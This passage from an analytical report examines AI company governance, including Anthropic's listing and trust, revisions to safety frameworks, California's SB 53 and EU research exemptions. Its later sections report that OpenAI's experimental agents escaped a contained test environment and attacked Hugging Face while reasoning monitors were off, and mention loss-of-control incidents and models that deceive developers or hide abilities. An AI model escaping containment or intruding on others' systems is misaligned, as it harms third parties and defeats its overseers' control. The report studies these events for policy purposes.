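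*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that people who buy its listed shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders together own roughly 10%. The founders keep their majority of the votes even if they give nearly all of those shares away, and lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days.

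Founders often keep control of listed technology companies, but the trust is unusual. Its independence in practice depends on the trustees. In October 2026 they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trust's main power is to choose directors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that it has no authority over strategy or daily management.

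The trust had not fully used that power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats in early October, four of which belonged to the trust. One of those four had been vacant since May, so for about five months the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

It is also unclear how well the trust can resist the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's governing agreement was still unpublished in early October. Mowshowitz concludes from the share-listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. The trust is thus well protected from outside investors but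 less so from Anthropic's own staff, many of whom would gain financially if the share price rose. OpenAI's staff were mainly responsible for Altman's return in 2023.

Still, Anthropic's public benefit is harder to remove than that of an ordinary public benefit corporation. Under the normal Delaware rule, the board would have to propose the change before the founders could approve it, and the trust chooses most of the board. If the trust appoints directors willing to refuse, the founders can't drop the public benefit with their 50.1% of the votes alone.

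### LMArena and its users' votes

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which AI companies soon used in their advertising. In April 2025 the researchers announced they would form a company and promised to keep the ranking neutral and open. A month later the company raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. It began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

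The company's main asset came from users who typed questions and voted for free. The research project's terms had allowed it to publish their conversations under CC BY or a similar licence, and CC BY permits commercial use. The researchers released a million conversations in 2023, and the company has continued to publish samples. Its paid evaluations also use people's votes. The users had therefore agreed to a good deal of reuse, but they had contributed to what looked like a university experiment and got no share in the business. A charity regulator reviewed the conversion of Blue Cross of California, but none reviewed this change because the votes had never belonged to a separate charity.

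Becoming a company may not have made LMArena's ranking less fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by researchers at Cohere and several universities, estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together got about 30%. It also found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed the criticism. Nearly all of this happened while LMArena was still a research project, so commercial developers already had an advantage before it had investors.

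### AI Now's comparison

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of large technology companies, published a report by Maroussia Lévesque on the day Anthropic began trading. Lévesque compares the missions and legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Google is a useful comparison because it has a similar mission but is an ordinary for-profit company. If legal form mattered much, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from Google when mission and profit conflict.

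Lévesque finds that they don't, and that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". This fits the theory of "amoral drift" by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, which predicts that market pressure and weak legal safeguards will slowly end a company's social mission. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* applies this theory to AI companies.

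The remedies in the announcement of the report, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), include securities law and shareholder activism, which both become more useful once a company is listed. For example, if a company falsely told investors that a safety body could stop a release, a regulator or shareholders could take it to court. Activists can also buy shares and put proposals to a vote. At Anthropic they would lose any vote the founders opposed, but they could still make the company explain itself in public.

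### Whether legal form has changed any decision

There would be good evidence against Lévesque's finding if a company made a costly decision that served its mission, and did so because its legal form required or protected that decision. The evidence would be stronger if an ordinary company in the same position had chosen profit instead.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department meets part of this test. In February 2026 the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as its own contract. It is hard to argue that Anthropic put profit first. But OpenAI, whose business is also a PBC, reached an agreement with the department within hours, which it said contained similar limits. Nothing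 public shows that Anthropic's trust influenced the refusal. The two companies probably acted differently more because of their leaders than because of their legal form, although PBC status would have helped Anthropic's directors if shareholders had sued.

The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are closer to what the test requires, because the committee's powers are part of the company's structure. However, OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the delays cost, and two state officials, acting under charity law, had made the committee's powers a condition of the restructuring. The delays are therefore weak evidence about a public benefit corporation with no ties to a charity.

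Google has served the public without any special legal form. Since 2022 it has given away, at some cost to itself, DeepMind's predictions of the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Outside AI, Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* cites Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site that became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2015 and has kept its public-benefit duty through changes of leadership and market pressure. Kickstarter shows that the form can last, but it never had to raise billions of dollars to stay in business.

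The claim that AI companies always resolve such conflicts in favour of profit is therefore too strong. Lévesque's more modest conclusion, that legal structure alone doesn't make companies keep their missions, fits all these cases. Three companies are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

The companies' best reply is that a developer must be able to pay for its models before it can influence how anyone uses them. A laboratory that falls behind can't study the most capable systems first-hand, and rivals and governments have less reason to listen to it. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Lévesque notes an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of the year, on revenue of $33.2 billion. In *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026),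 The Irish Times predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. On this argument, an unusual structure allows a company to take investors' money without giving them control, and Anthropic has done so.

Anthropic's structure protects it from shareholders' votes, but the company must still meet its financial commitments. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, about a sixth of its computing commitments, so most of the money for them will have to come from customers, lenders or new investors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when profit and mission conflict. The directors chosen by the trust could vote to hold back a profitable model for a year, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing it had ordered.

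## Safety commitments and the research label

Directors deciding whether to hold back a model can usually consult promises their company has already published in a charter, a list of principles or a safety framework. A safety framework sets out how a developer will test its models and limit their development or release as risks rise. Developers wrote many of these documents when they were research labs or had little to sell, and several have since rewritten them.

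### Whether a lab's promise binds the company

A research lab's public promise usually doesn't bind the company that the lab becomes, mainly because it never legally bound the lab. A company that takes over a lab's work may inherit its contracts and debts, but a public promise isn't a contract because its readers give nothing in return. US courts sometimes enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result, but hardly anyone could show that they lost money because OpenAI once offered to help a safer rival.

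Selling a product can give a promise more legal force than it had in the lab. The FTC can punish deception by companies but not by most genuine charities. Securities law protects investors, which charities don't have. A company that repeats the lab's old promise while selling subscriptions makes a new statement to people who may pay because of it. On the separate-acts view, the law should judge the company by that statement.

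Consumer law mostly punishes false statements. A company that leaves a safety policy online while ignoring it may be deceiving people, but announcing a weaker policy and explaining the change rarely deceives anyone. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise therefore has a good legal reason to withdraw it openly.

### Old and new wording

| Document | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
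| OpenAI's Charter | 2018: stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | No change |
| OpenAI's mission in its tax returns | For 2023: to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | For 2024: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| OpenAI's safety frameworks | Preparedness Framework, 2025: stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026: no such promise |
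| Google's AI Principles | 2018: no weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | 2025: human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023: no training of more dangerous models without adequate safeguards | 2026: match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and delay only in some circumstances |

The most unusual of these promises is in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI feared that a race to AGI would leave too little time for safety, so it promised to help a careful rival that was close to building it first. It wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The promise is still on OpenAI's website, and the company's agreement with California requires it to publish the Charter. But Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had given little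 public indication of how it now regards the promise. The campaign is hardly neutral, since one of its lawyers has since helped to sue OpenAI and four other developers, but it fairly asks how OpenAI would carry out the promise. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, so it could leave the promise on its website indefinitely without ever acting on it.

The deletion of "safely" probably means less than it seems to. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, read it as a sign that profit was becoming more important relative to safety. The tax return contains no explanation, but OpenAI had used nearly the same short wording in its Charter since 2018, and its agreement with California has a separate, stricter rule on safety. The deletion of the claim that OpenAI didn't need to generate a financial return is more informative, because by 2024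 that claim was plainly no longer true.

OpenAI's two safety frameworks exist side by side. It last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with a California law, SB 53, and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down" and lists several differences:

- The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The newer framework is largely about models it releases.
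- Under the older framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test models and their safeguards. Under the newer one, it "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The newer one does not.

The older framework still has some influence. In August 2026, after a preliminary finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI slowed its training and said it would adopt new safeguards. But the Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for models at that level, because OpenAI had planned to write them later, before any model got there. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and by the time of the campaign's September report it had classified Astra as critical without updating the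 framework. The campaigners are right that OpenAI was improvising. Whether it broke the promise to stop development is less clear, since outsiders don't know exactly what it paused and restarted.

Google made its weapons pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Google's reason explains why it might want defence work, but not why it needed to remove the whole list of uses it had ruled out, since it could have kept a narrower ban, for example on weapons that select and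 attack people without a human decision.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. It had originally promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. It now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, to publish regular reports on risk, and to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that stopping on its own wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the extra transparency but warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

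Kaplan's argument is serious, because a careful developer that stops may leave the field to careless ones. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and a promise to stop is useful only if the developer keeps it when stopping would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's new condition also depends on its own judgment of who is ahead, which may be hard to make when rivals keep their best models secret. In the same month, Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threats and lost a customer as a result, so it doesn't abandon every promise that hurts its business, though it did loosen the one that might have made it fall behind its rivals.

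OpenAI made a similar allowance in its 2025 framework, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its 2018 Charter, a careful rival's lead was a reason to stop racing. The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because the framework is about careless rivals, but a company in a race can easily conclude that its rivals are careless.

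### How a promise becomes enforceable

Consumer-protection law can apply to a promise that customers or the public heard. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part, a claimant can sue over a breach of another law, even if that law has no enforcement clause of its own. The Institute for Law & AI, for instance, expects the state to use this part to enforce a statute that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Other states have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI for deceptive trade practices over ChatGPT and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

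Private groups can use the Californian law too, but only to get a court order or their money back. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by accepting that staff time spent responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss.

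A contract has one big advantage over consumer law because the company can't withdraw its promise by publishing a new policy. A hospital that buys an AI service could require the developer to keep testing it to the standard in the developer's 2025 framework, and could claim damages if the developer switched to a weaker one. But only the hospital could enforce this, just as only California could enforce OpenAI's memorandum with the state.

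A statute can protect people who have no contract with the developer. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. It must not make misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. A developer may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

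New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators first passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer had promised. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law.

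Both laws fit the new-terms view in that they impose enforceable duties on companies that reach a certain size. But the companies largely write the terms themselves. The state specifies which subjects a framework must cover and lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The group said OpenAI had promised special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities,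 and had apparently not put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had shown no such ability in tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model.

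That admission is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. A developer may interpret its own document, but if it settles an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of release, the earlier promise hasn't limited what it can do. If the clarification changed the rule, OpenAI should have amended the framework and explained why. The evidence on autonomy was also thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

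Nobody has shown that the missing safeguards caused any harm, and a court might find OpenAI's reading reasonable. SB 53 doesn't penalise a developer for a statement about compliance made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but this doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

The complaint had led to no public outcome by early December 2026. The attorney general's office had announced no penalty or lawsuit over the release and hadn't cleared OpenAI. It told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 didn't allow The Midas Project to take the case to court itself. The promise was legally binding, but the public still doesn't know what it required. Even a loss would have cost OpenAI little, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the law's main duties cover.

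### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer basically has to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it. If the state punishes a company only for breaking its own promises, the company has an incentive to limit its legal risk by promising very little.

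OpenAI's conduct fits this prediction. Three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, it published the narrower framework, and according to Not For Private Gain, a breach of that framework is what exposes the company to penalties. Anthropic had already separated the two kinds of document in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary policy. Separate documents let a company make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy while accepting legal liability only for its compliance framework.

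Some explanations are more innocent. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so a document written for it may reasonably leave out other subjects. The European Commission was also due to gain powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2026, which gave OpenAI a reason to publish something that spring. And the division doesn't protect a company completely, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that falsely said it was following its voluntary policy could still be liable.

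Penalties also can't explain the largest retreats. Google dropped its weapons pledge before California passed SB 53, which wouldn't have covered the pledge anyway. Anthropic loosened its scaling policy after moving its legal obligations into a separate document. Both companies said the reason was competition. Penalties therefore seem to affect where companies put their promises more than whether they keep making them, though a few months of evidence from two companies isn't enough to settle the question.

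Removing the temptation requires a minimum that doesn't depend on the company's own text, like the one New York's legislators first proposed. SB 53 sets such a minimum only to a small extent. For example, its list of required subjects includes risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so OpenAI couldn't lawfully omit that subject from its framework, though it could cover it briefly.

### Where the EU's research exemptions end

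The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and this exemption can last as long as the model does. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, even if the company intends to sell it.

Suppose a university trains a model to predict how molecules bind and shares it with other laboratories. If the model's only purpose is scientific research, the Act doesn't apply to it. A company that later builds the model into diagnostic software for hospitals can't rely on the university's exemption, because the software has another purpose. If the company had developed the model itself, it would have been exempt while working on a prototype, but not once it supplied the software to customers.

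The exemption for unreleased models ends when a company first supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. A free trial or a release labeled "experimental" can therefore end it. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial of medical software on patients, and researchers must still follow other laws on privacy, copyright and computer crime.

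For the most powerful models, some duties begin before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training computation, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. A company that trains such a model for the European market therefore has to consider its risks before launch. The Act's requirements are much less clear for a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal research.

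### Products released as experiments

Companies also use the research label to explain why safety documents come late. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as an "experimental" version. Paying subscribers got it first, and within days anyone could use it for free. On 4 April Google offered developers a "preview" version with a price list. On 16 April, 22 days after the first release, it published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

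Google told TechCrunch that it hadn't published a model card because the release was experimental. It wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before general release, which came in June. This is a reasonable way to develop software, but the release wasn't very limited. Google was advertising the model's test scores and charging developers for access, and no users, free or paying, could read about its safety tests.

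In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. The commitments include a promise to be open about how it manages risks. Google said it was keeping them. The accusation was hard to prove because the commitments set no deadline for publication. Nobody has shown that the delay in publishing the safety document hurt anyone, but such a document is most useful to people who are still deciding whether to use a model.

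SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model's risk assessments by the time it deploys the model. This would have covered the paid preview of a sufficiently large model. But the definition of deployment excludes access that a developer gives outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that an experimental release to millions of people is mainly a way to collect feedback. That argument shouldn't succeed if those people are using the model for ordinary work, though no court has ruled on it.

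### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing did harm outside the company. OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, programs that work through a task largely on their own, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They reached it anyway, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers'.

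Researchers have a good reason to test models without all the safeguards that customers get, since they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. But this makes the research version more dangerous than the product, so it needs stronger containment and closer monitoring. OpenAI missed several warnings. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's own technical report, says staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that check models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

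Most of the promises and laws in this area apply when a model is released, and these models had not been. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI had not offered the attacking versions to the public. The EU's exemption for testing before release would probably have applied, because an accidental escape is not obviously a "test in real-world conditions", even though it had real-world effects.

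SB 53 covers internal use, but its incident rules are a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test the developer designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A lawyer could argue either way on whether the attack meets those conditions.

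Other laws apply whether or not a model is a product. A company that breaks into someone else's computers can face a claim under computer-crime law whether it was doing research or business, although the claimant may have to show that someone intended the intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has brought such a claim against OpenAI in California, and that OpenAI calls it completely without merit.

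### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation in September. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the state was also monitoring whether AI companies comply with its laws. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

One legal ground is the Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A voluntary promise can acquire legal force under this law because the state only has to prove that OpenAI's description of its safeguards was likely to mislead people, not that OpenAI owed anyone a particular safeguard. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators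 about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27.

The gap between the two figures looks bad but doesn't prove deception. Bot Mutiny quotes comments from The Guardian in which OpenAI says most cases were low in severity and had little or no effect. If OpenAI had said it was publishing only the serious ones, the gap could be consistent with honest reporting. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

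The other ground is public nuisance, which means interference with a right that a whole community shares. Cities and states have used it against polluters, and in 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier. A nuisance claim doesn't require a promise or a product. The difficulty for the state is that Hugging Face is one private company, and the state has to show a danger to the public at large. It points to other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including some into foreign government databases with health information, and argues that anyone with an internet connection could be next.

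The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI tests models. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties, but judges can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading communications about pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of two consumer laws. The Unfair Competition Law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53.

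In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These reports may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they are no defence to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed those precautions.

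The suit doesn't appear to rely on the restructuring terms. The complaint's title page and introduction cite neither the 2025 memorandum nor SB 53, and Xinhua and Boone report no claim under either. SB 53 could still be a basis for a claim under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law. The suit names the Foundation, which controls the company, as a defendant, but that alone doesn't accuse it of breaking the agreement.

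Bonta had practical reasons to choose these grounds. The memorandum sets no penalties, and he would struggle to prove a breach of its mission-only rule on safety without evidence of what the directors considered. He can start the deception claim with OpenAI's public statements and its reports on the attack. If the case goes ahead, though, the state can demand internal documents, including any board minutes from June and July that mention the tests.
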